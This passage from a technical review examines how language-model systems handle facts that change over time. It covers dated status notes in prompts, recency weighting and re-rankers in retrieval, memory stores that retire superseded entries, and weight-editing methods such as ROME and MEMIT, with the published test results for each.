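The size of the main effect is not surprising, because the two prompts differ only in the evaluation date and the researchers made the swap in the first layer, which is nearly the same as retyping the date. They learned more by tracing how the date reaches the last word of the prompt, where the answer forms. In Llama, 75% of the effect had arrived by about halfway through the layers, and in Qwen, 80% had arrived by about four-fifths of the way through. Some of the attention heads that carried the effect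 also influenced ordinary date comparisons and decisions about whether a number passes a threshold.

The large models therefore seem to handle an end date much like any other limit, by checking which side of it a number falls on. That would help explain why a stated end date works so much better, since the comparison needs a limit.

### Notes that developers already write

Some developers put recent changes straight into their system prompts. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) gives January 2025 as the end of that model's reliable knowledge. The version of 9 November 2026 adds several later or easily missed facts:

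- Donald Trump won the 2024 election and took office on 20 January 2025.
- Anthropic suspended access to two newer models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted them.
- For eating disorders, the model should refer people to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because an older helpline has permanently closed.

The export-control note is the most carefully written. It dates each step, links to a statement, and includes a warning that the model has no other source for these events and an instruction to look for newer information if the model can search. The note about the president has a start date but no review date, so somebody will have to remember to edit it after the next change of president.

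Such notes go out of date. On 23 October, the same prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's most recent models, and by 9 November it listed Fable 5.2 instead. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends a clause for Gemini 3 Flash that ends "Remember it is 2026 this year". That clause will be false from 1 January 2027, so a program should fill in the year instead.

Google's clause tells the model to use the current date when it writes search queries. This may matter more than the date's effect on remembered facts, because a query with the wrong year can miss the new document. Google also offers a clause that tells the model to rely only on the supplied text. The tests with outdated medical documents showed that such instructions make old documents more harmful, so this clause is risky unless someone has already removed those documents.

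Of the notes that can be added to a prompt, the training cutoff gives the model the least information. When France called early elections in the summer of 2024, the Claude model in use at the time had training data only up to April. Anthropic responded by stating the cutoff more clearly in the system prompt. This can lead the model to warn that things may have changed instead of giving a confident wrong answer, but it doesn't supply the new election date.

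Few studies have tested such notes. The closest test is the version of Phan and Nguyen's question that begins "after the 2025 reorganization", which mentions the change but not its result. It helped models that had learned of the reform, but some others apparently guessed. MiniMax-M3's accuracy rose from zero to 43%, although a date alone had almost no effect, so the model was probably naming a plausible neighbouring province. The phrase also changed accuracy on unaffected places by ten points or more in 17 of 41 models that had not passed the test for knowing the reform. A note should therefore give the new value and specify which cases the change covers.

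### One changed rule, before and after

A typical prompt about Vietnamese addresses might contain today's date, a dated document and a plain question:

> Today is 5 December 2026.
>
> Document, written in 2024: A Vietnamese postal address names the ward, the district and the province.
>
> Question: Which administrative units does a Vietnamese postal address name?

The revised prompt keeps the document and adds a note on its status:

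> Today is 5 December 2026.
>
> Document, written in 2024: A Vietnamese postal address names the ward, the district and the province.
>
> Status: This rule applied up to and including 30 June 2025. Since 1 July 2025, addresses in all provinces name only the ward and the province, because districts no longer exist. Source: Law on the Organization of Local Government. Last checked: 5 December 2026.
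>
> Question: As of 5 December 2026, which administrative units does a Vietnamese postal address name?

The note names the last day of the old rule and the first day of the new one, because "until 1 July" may or may not include 1 July. The old rule stays in the prompt because a user may ask about a contract from 2024. For such a question, the program should put the contract's date after "as of" or leave the prefix out. Nobody has tested this exact wording, so an operator should try it with questions about dates before and after the change.

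### Who supplies the end date, and what happens if it is wrong

The model can't supply the date when a fact stopped applying. When Ahmed and colleagues asked two small models whether medical documents were outdated, one of them also rejected nearly half of the current documents. The date has to come from whoever changed the rule, such as a court, a ministry or a guideline body, and the operator has to copy it into the prompt or the document store. Companies that use Anthropic's models through its API also have to supply today's date, because Anthropic's *system prompts* page says that updates to the prompts of its own apps don't apply to the API.

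Often no source gives an exact end date. If a guideline still had the old advice on 3 March but had the new advice on 10 May, the note should include both dates, and the system should flag questions about the weeks between them. If nobody has announced a change, the note should include the date of the last check rather than an invented end date. For example, the note on Hungary's prime minister would read "Péter Magyar, in office since 9 May 2026, confirmed on 24 October 2026".

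Ahmed and colleagues used only correct end dates. But a model that follows a correct end date in 50 of 50 cases will probably follow a wrong one too. It would then drop advice too early or keep it after it has lapsed. This mistake is harder to notice than one caused by an ordinary outdated document, because the answer comes with a precise date and a source.

Giving a model the wrong current date can make it answer with outdated facts. Phan and Nguyen told models in the system prompt that it was 1 January 2025, before the reform. With this false date, Claude Opus 5.5 named only the old province in at least 80% of its answers to one set of questions, compared with 6% without it. A server that keeps reusing a saved prompt could cause the same error, even if the date was correct when the prompt was saved.

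When a program generates end dates, even a low error rate can mark many valid rules as ended, because most rules in a store have usually not changed. Suppose a program reviews 1,000 rules, of which 50 have lapsed. If it finds all 50 but also marks 2% of the other 950 as ended, it retires 19 valid rules along with the 50 outdated ones. A person should check each end date against the text that repealed the rule before the date is added to a prompt.

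## Ranking current documents first and retiring old entries

A status note helps only if the document it accompanies reaches the prompt. Earlier in the process, the search can rank newer documents higher, or the store can stop returning an entry once a newer one has replaced it.

### Why similarity does not favor the current version

Suppose a store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the later statement "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and someone asks which team the cyclist is with now. The statements differ only in the team, which the question can't mention because it is the answer. Their similarity scores are therefore nearly equal, and incidental details of the encoding determine which ranks first. Murshed, who gives this example, asked such questions about 468 Wikidata facts that had changed. Vector search ranked an outdated statement first for 53% of them and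 the current one first for 46%. Keyword search ranked an outdated statement first for 59%.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tested 98 pairs of statements and found that similarity did not reliably distinguish updates from rephrasings. This makes it hard to catch updates by replacing any stored statement that is very similar to a new one. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.800 when the second statement only rephrased the first and 0.812 when it contradicted the first. Contradictions can score high because they may change very little. Changing a timeout from 1800 to 3600 seconds alters one number, whereas a paraphrase can alter most of the words. With only 32 pairs of one kind and 22 of the other, so small a difference doesn't prove that contradictions are more similar, but the two groups clearly overlap. No cut-off reliably identified the duplicates,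 and even at 0.98, five of the 15 pairs above it were not rephrasings.

### Re-rankers and outdated passages

A re-ranker reads the question and a passage together, so it can take a date into account. In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 re-rankers do this. They took facts from Wikidata that had at least two dated values since January 2020, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. They then found Wikipedia revisions whose summary boxes gave the latest value, and others whose boxes gave an earlier one. Each question came with one passage that gave the current answer and 50 that did not. Some of the 50 came from the same up-to-date revision but lacked the answer, and others were outdated passages from older revisions or a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Every question and passage had a timestamp that the re-ranker could read.

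An and colleagues wrote 3,658 questions in two forms, one with a phrase such as "most recent" and one that implies the present only through its tense. They scored the re-rankers by *mean average precision*. Each question has one right passage, so a re-ranker scores 100 for ranking it first, 50 for second and 33 for third. Average scores ranged from 24 to 66. The best re-ranker overall, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, scored 66 on questions with such a phrase and 59 on those that relied on tense.

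When the re-rankers placed wrong passages above the right one, 84% to 98% of those passages were outdated. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers are biased towards older passages that match the question well. The percentage alone doesn't establish a bias, because it depends on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. If 90% were, then about 90% of the wrong passages that a random ordering placed above the right one would be outdated too. But operators can still expect that when a wrong passage displaces the right one, it will usually give an old answer.

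A re-ranker with a low score may also still place the right passage near the top. GPT-4o scored only 50 as a re-ranker on the explicit questions, but it put the right passage among the first five for 99% of them. A system that forwards the top five passages would nearly always include the current one, along with old ones.

An and colleagues then compared ways to improve Qwen3-Reranker-8B. For stable facts, they used ordinary search questions and gave each question and passage a random date.

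| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM, which adds a time score to the relevance score | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG, which handles meaning and time in separate modules | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Further training on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| New instruction, tuned for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| New instruction, tuned for a balance | 77.7 | 61.0 |

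TempRALM gained 15 points on changing facts and lost 21 on stable ones. The loss on stable facts is close to a worst case, because random dates contain no information and preferring newer passages can only do harm. The trade-off is avoidable, since the balanced instruction gained as much as TempRALM on changing facts and lost nothing on stable ones.

A program generated the new instructions by showing a language model cases in which the re-ranker had put a wrong passage too high, then having it criticise the current instruction and write a better one. The program also combined instructions that did well on changing facts with ones that did well on stable facts. After each round, it kept only the instructions that no other instruction beat on both kinds of fact. An operator can use such an instruction without retraining anything, but the re-ranker must accept instructions.

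### A score for recency

A simpler method adds a bonus for recent documents to the similarity score. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses this formula by default:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age/h)

Here *h* is the half-life in days, which Grofsky sets to 14. Suppose an outdated page has a similarity of 0.85 and is 400 days old, while the current page has a similarity of 0.75.

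| Page | Age | Score at h = 14 | Score at h = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated, similarity 0.85 | 400 days | 0.595 | 0.659 |
| Current, similarity 0.75 | 7 days | 0.737 | 0.817 |
| Current, similarity 0.75 | 60 days | 0.540 | 0.763 |

With a half-life of 14 days, the current page ranks above the outdated one when it is a week old but falls below it after 29 days, even though the fact has not changed again. By then both pages count as old, so similarity decides the order. With a half-life of 180 days, the current page still ranks first at 60 days, scoring 0.763 to the outdated page's 0.659.

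The longer half-life only postpones the reversal. If the outdated page is 340 days older than the current one, it returns to first place when the current page is about 296 days old. Any formula of this kind has the same weakness, because both pages' bonuses shrink towards zero. If a prime minister serves four years, the system needs a half-life of years, or it will start to name the predecessor halfway through the term.

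The bonus can also lift a page that doesn't answer the question. Suppose someone asks when Hungary joined the European Union. A ten-year-old page with the answer, 2004, has a similarity of 0.90 and scores 0.63. A story published today about a dispute between Hungary and the EU has a similarity of only 0.50 but scores 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65, so it ranks higher. With these weights, the bonus for a page published today can make up for a similarity that is up to 0.43 lower.

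Grofsky's tests show how much depends on the settings. In a log of 849,579 computer logins, the default settings failed to bring the newest relevant entry into the top ten for either of two queries. With a half-life of three days and a weight of 0.7 on recency, both queries succeeded. The harder test used 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities and five queries, such as one for the latest SQL injection flaws:

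| Ranking | Newest relevant item in the top ten | Share of the top ten that was relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0 of 5 | 84% |
| The 50 most similar, then sorted by date | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| Recency weight 0.3, half-life 14 days | 2 of 5 | 76% |
| Recency weight 0.7, half-life 14 days | 3 of 5 | 68% |

Sorting a shortlist by date did so badly because the newest relevant item was among the 50 most similar for only one of the five queries. For the privilege escalation query, it ranked 2,173rd. Recency therefore has to influence which documents make the shortlist, or the re-ranker won't receive the new one. Five queries are too few to compare settings reliably. Grofsky's measure also gives credit for finding the newest item on a topic, whether or not any fact has changed.

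### Different decay rates for different facts

The EU treaty example suggests that the half-life should depend on the kind of fact. Half of all statements about a country's prime minister may be out of date within a few years, but the year Hungary joined the EU will not change. If the program classifies a question as being about a permanent fact, it can apply a practically endless half-life to every page. The old page then scores 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93, against 0.65 for today's story.

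Karhade, whose Wikipedia data showed how unevenly statements age, makes the same point with the example of a cancer patient. In 2025, the patient still has a gene mutation recorded in 2021, but a scan finding from 2023 may no longer hold. A single decay rate would discount the mutation more than the scan because it was recorded earlier. In simulated health records for 1,163 patients, the typical life of a recorded value ranged from about 21 years for permanent conditions to one day for some blood counts. It was a year for blood pressure and similar readings.

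But in Karhade's search test, separate rates did not clearly beat ignoring time. The top ten held slightly more current entries (26.6% against 24.8%), but the first correct entry tended to rank lower. An operator who can't estimate separate rates would do better to leave time out of the score for questions about stable facts than to apply one half-life to everything.

### When a recent date counts for too much

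Some re-rankers respond to dates even when dates are irrelevant. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven language models rank 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. They then put an invented publication date in front of each passage and ran the ranking again. The last passage was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier than the one below, so the top passage was dated 1926.

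After this change, the average date of the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years more recent, depending on the model and the set of queries. One passage moved 95 places. In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and repeated the question. Llama 3 8B reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. The effect was generally smaller in larger models, but it appeared in all of them.

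These numbers probably overstate the bias. The top ten started with the oldest possible dates, so even a random reshuffling would have made their average date later. A control run with a meaningless label in place of the date would have shown how much of the shift was due to dates, but Fang and colleagues do not report one. The shift is also small compared with the 90 years a complete reversal of the list would have produced.

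This result can be consistent with FRESCO, in which the re-rankers, including GPT-4o, failed to put the newer passage first. A model can treat a date as a weak sign of quality for every question. That preference would be too weak to put the newer passage first when a fact has changed, but strong enough to distort the ranking when the fact is stable. A re-ranker would do better to use the date only when the question calls for it, as the tuned instructions in FRESCO encourage.

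A weak preference for recent dates is also easy to exploit. Fang and colleagues point out that most web page updates are minor and that even correcting a typo can reset the "last updated" line. An operator should therefore prefer the date the content last changed, if the source provides it.

### First place is not enough

Even a perfect ranking may not produce a correct answer, because the prompt can still include the old version after the new one. Murshed took the two most similar statements and put the newer one first, which raised the share of questions with the current statement on top from 46% to 93%. Yet when Qwen 2.5 14B answered from the first five statements, without dates, its accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. GLM-4.6 improved only from 61% to 68%. When the same statements were given in reverse order, Qwen's accuracy rose by 14 points instead of falling by 23, so this model apparently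 gives more weight to the last statement than to the first.

When each statement included its year, both models got 94% to 96% of the questions right, with or without the re-ranking. Dates helped much more here than in the earlier tests with Vietnamese addresses and Wikipedia passages. Murshed's statements are single sentences, and the newest one is always correct, so the model only has to find the latest year.

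The alternative is to keep the old statement out of the prompt. When the store overwrote each old value, both models reached 97% to 98% even without dates. Retiring old entries may therefore add only a few points for an operator with trustworthy dates on every document. It matters more if the store returns no dates, or if the prompt has too little room for several versions of each fact.

### Retiring the old value by rule

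Yadav's company makes MemStrata, a memory store for AI agents that retires old entries in a *bi-temporal ledger*. Such a ledger keeps both the validity interval of every entry and the moment when the store recorded it. Database researchers worked out the idea in the 1980s. For Hungary, a ledger might look like this:

| Subject and relation | Value | True from | True until | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
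| Hungary, prime minister | Viktor Orbán | 2010 | 9 May 2026 | 1 March 2026 |
| Hungary, prime minister | Péter Magyar | 9 May 2026 | | 11 May 2026 |

If the system named Orbán on 10 May, an auditor could tell from the last column that the store had not yet recorded the change.

When a new statement arrives, MemStrata follows a fixed *supersession* rule, which means that a newer value replaces an older one:

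1. A program splits the statement into a subject, a relation and a value.
2. It converts the subject and relation to a standard form and looks for a current entry with the same pair.
3. If that entry has a different value, the program fills in its end date, links it to its replacement and adds the new entry.
4. If the value is the same, the statement counts as a confirmation. If there is no such entry, the program stores a new fact.

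An ordinary search covers only entries without an end date. Ended entries stay in the ledger for questions about the past. The rule doesn't require a similarity threshold or a language model to compare the two versions.

Yadav tested the rule on four sets of 20 to 30 changes in software projects, such as a renamed function or a new version number. A model answered 20% to 43% of the questions correctly with ordinary retrieval and 95% to 100% with the ledger. When the prompt required an answer, the model gave stale answers 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0% to 3% with the ledger. On two sets of questions about facts that had not changed, the ledger scored 82% and 30%, about the same as ordinary retrieval at 86% and 30%. An earlier version, which also merged similar statements to save space, scored 62% and 13% on these sets, so a store should retire only the statements that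 a new one contradicts and keep the others unchanged.

The comparison overstates MemStrata's advantage. Yadav made the old and new statements identical except for the value and gave neither a date, so ordinary retrieval had no information about which was newer, while MemStrata used the order in which they arrived. The gains therefore show the value of knowing the order, which an operator can also supply by including dates in the prompt. The statements were also easy to split into parts. On messier text, the program did this correctly only about 44% of the time, and Yadav left that test out of the results.

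### Recognising the same fact

The rule works only if the program can tell that two statements are about the same fact. Murshed made this harder by shortening names after their first mention, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard". The table shows how often the current statement came first.

| How the store recognises the same fact | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the full name | 97% | 17% |
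| Similarity above a cut-off | 86% | 51% |
| Matching on groups of shared letters | 97% | 71% |
| The same matching, applied to the question too | 99% | 83% |
| Perfect recognition when storing | 98% | 83% |

So a store that looks reliable in a test with full names can fail on ordinary notes, where people use a full name once and then shorten it. Matching the names in the question as well as in the store recovered most of the loss without extra overhead.

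A match that is too loose retires entries that are still valid. *TASK Memory* (2026) reports that matching entries only by their address in the store wrongly retired 47% of the entries in a collection about one subject. For example, a patient's warfarin dose and blood pressure share a subject, but neither replaces the other. The paper's automatic method therefore also uses the answering model to check whether the new entry replaces the old one. In the simplest setup, this lowered Qwen3-8B's stale-answer rate on revised facts from 53% to 9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it eliminated stale answers, but accuracy on the same facts fell from 70% to 59%.

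*MEMOIR* (2026) is more cautious. It considers a pair of entries only if their similarity is at least 0.85 and a simple word-based check finds signs of a contradiction. A model then judges, in three separate prompts, whether the newer entry directly replaces the older one, whether it comes later in time, and whether both could still be true. The store retires the old entry only if more than 60% of the verdicts (at least two of the three) support retiring it. It keeps the retired entry, so an operator can reverse a mistake. Because the first step requires high similarity, the method will miss an update worded very differently from the old entry.

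These choices affect many people, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run background processes that rewrite what their assistants remember about a user, according to *Supersede* (2026). Murshed tested three software libraries that developers use for the same purpose, and an editing method from an earlier paper, on 150 facts:

- Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced statements as no longer valid, but its standard search ignored the marks. The current statement came first for only 35% of questions. Using the marks raised this to 83%.
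- One release of Mem0 compared new statements with old ones, but a later release no longer did, although updating was part of the published design.
- LangMem, with one of two models, combined old and new values into short histories, from which the answering model got 61% of the questions right.
- ERASE, the editing method, has a model keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts nearest to each new one. With the larger model, 98% of the final answers were right. The smaller one also deleted facts about unrelated people, and for 13% of the facts no version came back from the search.

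After every upgrade, an operator should therefore test a memory product by changing a fact and then asking for it, rather than rely on a description of how the product handles updates.

### When an old value comes back

A store that always treats the latest statement as current can easily end up with outdated values by accident. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, entered 130 old statements about software projects into MemStrata, followed by their 130 replacements. The answering model then got 98.5% of questions about the current values right. Next, Yadav entered the old statements again, word for word, as if an agent had reopened the old files. MemStrata treated each repeated statement as an update and retired the current value. Accuracy fell to 10.8%, and 88.5% of the answers gave the old value. Ordinary retrieval, which has no rule for retiring entries, still got 53.1% right.

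Yadav then added a guard that prevents the store from restoring a value it has already retired. This brought accuracy back to 97.7% on the same cases that had revealed the problem. But the guard also blocks values that become correct again, such as Donald Trump as president in 2025.

Suppose the store receives A, then B, then A again. The right answer is B if the last A comes from an old file, but A if the fact has changed back. A fixed rule that uses only this sequence gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. A larger model with the same information would have the same difficulty.

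If the store compares the dates of documents rather than when it read them, an article from April 2026 cannot reopen an entry that closed on 9 May, however late the store reads it. A document reporting a real return would have a later date. Yadav's statements had no dates, so the experiment didn't test this remedy. This remedy also fails if copying a file gives it a new date. For important facts, the store should accept a return only from a source with the authority to announce one, such as an official gazette or a project's record of changes. The word "reverted" in a retrieved document is not enough, since anyone can write it.

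Correcting a mistaken update differs from recording that a fact has changed back. In an example from *MoM* (2026), a client's budget rises from $30,000 to $50,000 in the notes, but a week later the user says the second figure was an error. A store that has deleted the first figure can't restore it. The design in *MoM* keeps replaced values and has separate operations for replacing a value, revoking a mistaken update, and marking two values as disputed, among others. If two messages name different meeting rooms and nothing shows which is right, the system keeps both until a later message settles the matter.

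A system that keeps old values should retrieve them only when the question is about the past. When Yadav put each retired value beside the current one, in the form "was A; is now B", accuracy fell from 95.4% to 84.6%. *Ground Truth First* (2026) found that a store that displayed its replaced entries produced correct answers to 72 of 81 questions, compared with 79 for one that described the history in running text.

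It is unclear how much a supersession rule can cover. Yadav's 130 changes came from 707 software fixes, and the extraction program rejected the other 577 because it found no single changed value in them. Most of the rejected fixes apparently altered a program's logic. For such changes, Yadav suggests marking any stored summary as out of date and retrieving the current code instead.

### Updates that nobody states

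A rule that compares values also fails when the update is only implied. A user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work every day, then say months later, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday". The second statement doesn't mention commuting, so the rule leaves the commuting entry unchanged, even though the assistant should not suggest a bicycle route for next week.

*STALE*, which is separate from Murshed's StaleBench, contains 400 such cases in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new statement concerns the same attribute as the old one, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as with the broken leg. Each case has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old situation still holds. The second assumes that it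 does, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides daily. The third asks for advice, such as a commuting plan, without mentioning either statement.

| System and kind of case | Direct question | Question with an outdated premise | Request for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on effect | 69% | 14% | 55% |
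| GPT-5.4, same attribute | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, knock-on effect | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| CUPMEM, same attribute | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMEM, knock-on effect | 89% | 75% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best ordinary model, with 55.2% overall. It usually recognised that a situation was outdated when asked about it, but accepted the same situation as current when the user assumed it was. The newest models in the test date from March 2026, so current ones may do better.

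Adding a memory store helped little. All five existing systems used GPT-4o-mini, and four of them scored between 5% and 8%, slightly lower than the model scored without a store. The fifth, LightMem, scored 17.8%. It retrieved the new statement for 78% of the questions with an outdated premise, but still answered 99% of those 78% wrongly. When the new statement was first added, the old one was among its three nearest entries in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update.

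CUPMEM, built by the team behind the test, is designed to make that judgement more thoroughly. When new information arrives, it searches for old entries about the same attribute and for entries in areas that the change could affect. A model then decides whether to keep each entry, retire it, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the first two kinds of question. CUPMEM was much worse than Gemini at giving advice that fitted the new situation, so it seems better at blocking old assumptions than at using new information.

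Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one knock-on case, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the expected answer is that the user no longer lives there. A holiday in Arizona would explain the scorpion equally well. A store that retired a home address on such evidence would often be wrong, so marking the address as doubtful would be safer.

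The case of the broken leg needs different handling because the leg will heal. If the store retires the entry about cycling to work, the assistant may still be recommending the bus a year later, since the user is unlikely to announce that they have started cycling again. It would be better to suspend the entry until a review date and then ask the user.

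## Changing the model's weights to hold the new fact

The remedies described so far leave the old answer in the model's weights, so the model can still give it when nobody supplies a current document. *Knowledge editing* changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer for a chosen fact. Further training on new text can do the same for thousands of facts at once. A model has no single internal date that an operator could move forward, so every changed fact needs its own update. If the model has already learned the change but still tends to give the old answer, adding a date to the question may be enough, without changing the weights.

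### Where a model looks up a fact

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a *feed-forward network*, which transforms the numbers at one position in the text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of the model that supplies a remembered fact. They gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and added random noise to the subject's name. Then they used activation patching to restore the model's original numbers one point at a time.

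Over 1,000 sentences, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last piece of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward network's output at that piece brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention brought back only 1.6. So the feed-forward networks in the middle layers seem to retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

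### Storing a new value under an old key

ROME, the editing method in the same paper, treats one of these networks as a key-value store. Its second weight matrix *W* multiplies an incoming vector, the key *k*, and returns another vector, the value *v*. The key represents the subject and the value contains what the model knows about it. To change Hungary's prime minister, ROME would work as follows:

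1. Run the model on the word "Hungary" after about 50 short random texts, record the vector that reaches *W* each time, and average these vectors to get the key *k**.
2. Search for a value *v** that makes the model continue "The prime minister of Hungary is" with "Péter Magyar" when it replaces the network's output at "Hungary". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Hungary is a" close to what they were.
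3. Find new weights *Ŵ* that return *v** for *k** and change the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. If the columns of *K* are the keys already in use and the columns of *V* are their values, the objective is

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

and the solution, with C = KKᵀ, is

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Nobody has a list of all the keys in a trained model, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from a sample of Wikipedia text.

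The formula also gives the side effects. Any other key *k* receives a share of the same change, equal to

k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

Suppose keys have two entries, the new key is (1, 1), and the existing keys use the first entry more, so *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A key of (1, 0) then receives 20% of the change and a key of (0, 1) receives 80%. Without *C*, both would receive 50%. ROME thus moves the disturbance towards keys that the model seldom uses, but can't remove it. If Slovakia's key resembles Hungary's, the edit will also affect Slovakia.

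ROME stores one fact at a time. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts with a method called MEMIT, which drops the strict condition and minimises the total error over old and new facts:

Σ_old ‖Ŵkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_new ‖Ŵkᵢ − vᵢ‖²

The change to the weights is then

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *K*₁ contains the new keys, and *R* is the difference between the desired values and those the old weights return. *C*₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled text, multiplied by a number λ that sets how strongly to protect old facts. For a single new fact, the layer stores a fraction q/(1 + q) of the desired change, where q = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. If *q* is 4, it stores 80%. Doubling λ halves *q* to 2 and lowers the fraction to 67%. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference between the two methods as ROME requiring the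 new value exactly while MEMIT accepts an approximation.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it uses layers 3 to 8. It makes a sixth of the needed change in the first of these layers, a fifth of what remains in the next, and so on until it makes the rest in the last. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of the facts, compared with 21.0% after applying ROME 10,000 times. Researchers still use MEMIT as a reference method, for example in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026).

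### Why early success rates were too high

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits under the conditions a user would encounter. They drew 19,249 questions from three ordinary question sets and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. Six editing methods corrected an average of 38.5% of Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers, although earlier studies had reported about 96%.

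Most of the difference came from the scoring. Earlier tests used *teacher forcing*, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece and checks whether the model predicts each next piece. A model that would have started with "Viktor" is still given "Péter", and earns partial credit if it continues with "Magyar". Teacher forcing also cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. An edited model asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon might produce "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" and pass, because the test stops after "April 1st".

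The table gives results for Llama-3-8b. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. GRACE and WISE store new facts in added modules.

| Method | One edit, old scoring | One edit, realistic scoring | 1,000 edits in a row, realistic scoring | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 56% | 23% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 99% | 69% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 97% | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 100% | 2% | 2% | 100% |
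| WISE | 91% | 12% | 7% | 10% |

The single-edit scores partly reflect the model's failure to stop after giving the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8b only the question and let it write freely, its answers after a ROME edit were right 95% of the time when cut off at the length of the correct answer, but only 48% of the time when judged in full. The model usually gave the new fact but then repeated it or added something false, which a user would still see.

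No method that could edit in batches reached 30% on 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b, whatever the batch size. The low scores are therefore hard to blame only on making edits one at a time, though that is unfair to MEMIT, which can store them all together and did best that way.

### Consequences that do not follow

A person who learns that Hungary's prime minister is Magyar can also say which country Magyar governs. Researchers who study model editing call this ability *portability*. It covers reversed questions, questions that use a different name for the same person, and questions that combine the new fact with another.

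Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested a newer method, AlphaEdit, which restricts each edit to weight changes that should leave existing knowledge intact. After a long series of edits, Llama-3.1-8B gave the new answer to 69% of the edited questions and 56% of reworded ones, but answered only 9% of questions about the edits' consequences correctly. A comparison method, SCR, stored the same facts as text and retrieved them when needed. The next table compares the two methods on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

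| | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| AlphaEdit | 46% | 35% | 8% |
| Retrieval (SCR) | 90% | 90% | 45% |

The edit did barely better than no update on the consequences of the new fact. Retrieval also missed more than half of these consequences, so giving a model a new fact as text doesn't ensure that it draws the right conclusions.

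Ren and colleagues found that an edit could make a reasoning model produce the right next word while its longer chain of reasoning went back to the outdated fact. The model sometimes invented an explanation to connect the two.

### What many edits do to the rest of the model

Ren and colleagues suggest a geometric reason for the damage. A layer's output varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If σ is the strength of the signal in a direction over *n* samples, its typical size is σ/√n, so a change of size *c* has the relative size

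√n·|c| / σ

In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the signal in the strongest direction is about 128 million times as strong as the signal in the weakest. A change that is negligible in the strongest direction can therefore far exceed the normal signal in the weakest one.

The calculation doesn't show that these changes do harm, because a change in a direction with almost no signal may not matter. Larger relative changes were correlated with lower success for ROME and MEMIT, but the changes grow and success falls as edits accumulate, so the correlation could arise without one causing the other. There was no significant correlation for AlphaEdit.

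For a system that also searches, the most worrying side effect concerns facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then tested how it chose between its own memory and a supplied passage on 174 other facts. The measure was

log P(passage's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

In an unedited model, this measure varies widely from fact to fact, which allows the model to accept some passages and reject others. MEMIT reduced the spread by 38%. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 36% on a cautious setting. On average, LoRA made the model less likely to accept passages and MEMIT made it more likely to, but both made it worse at separating good passages from bad.

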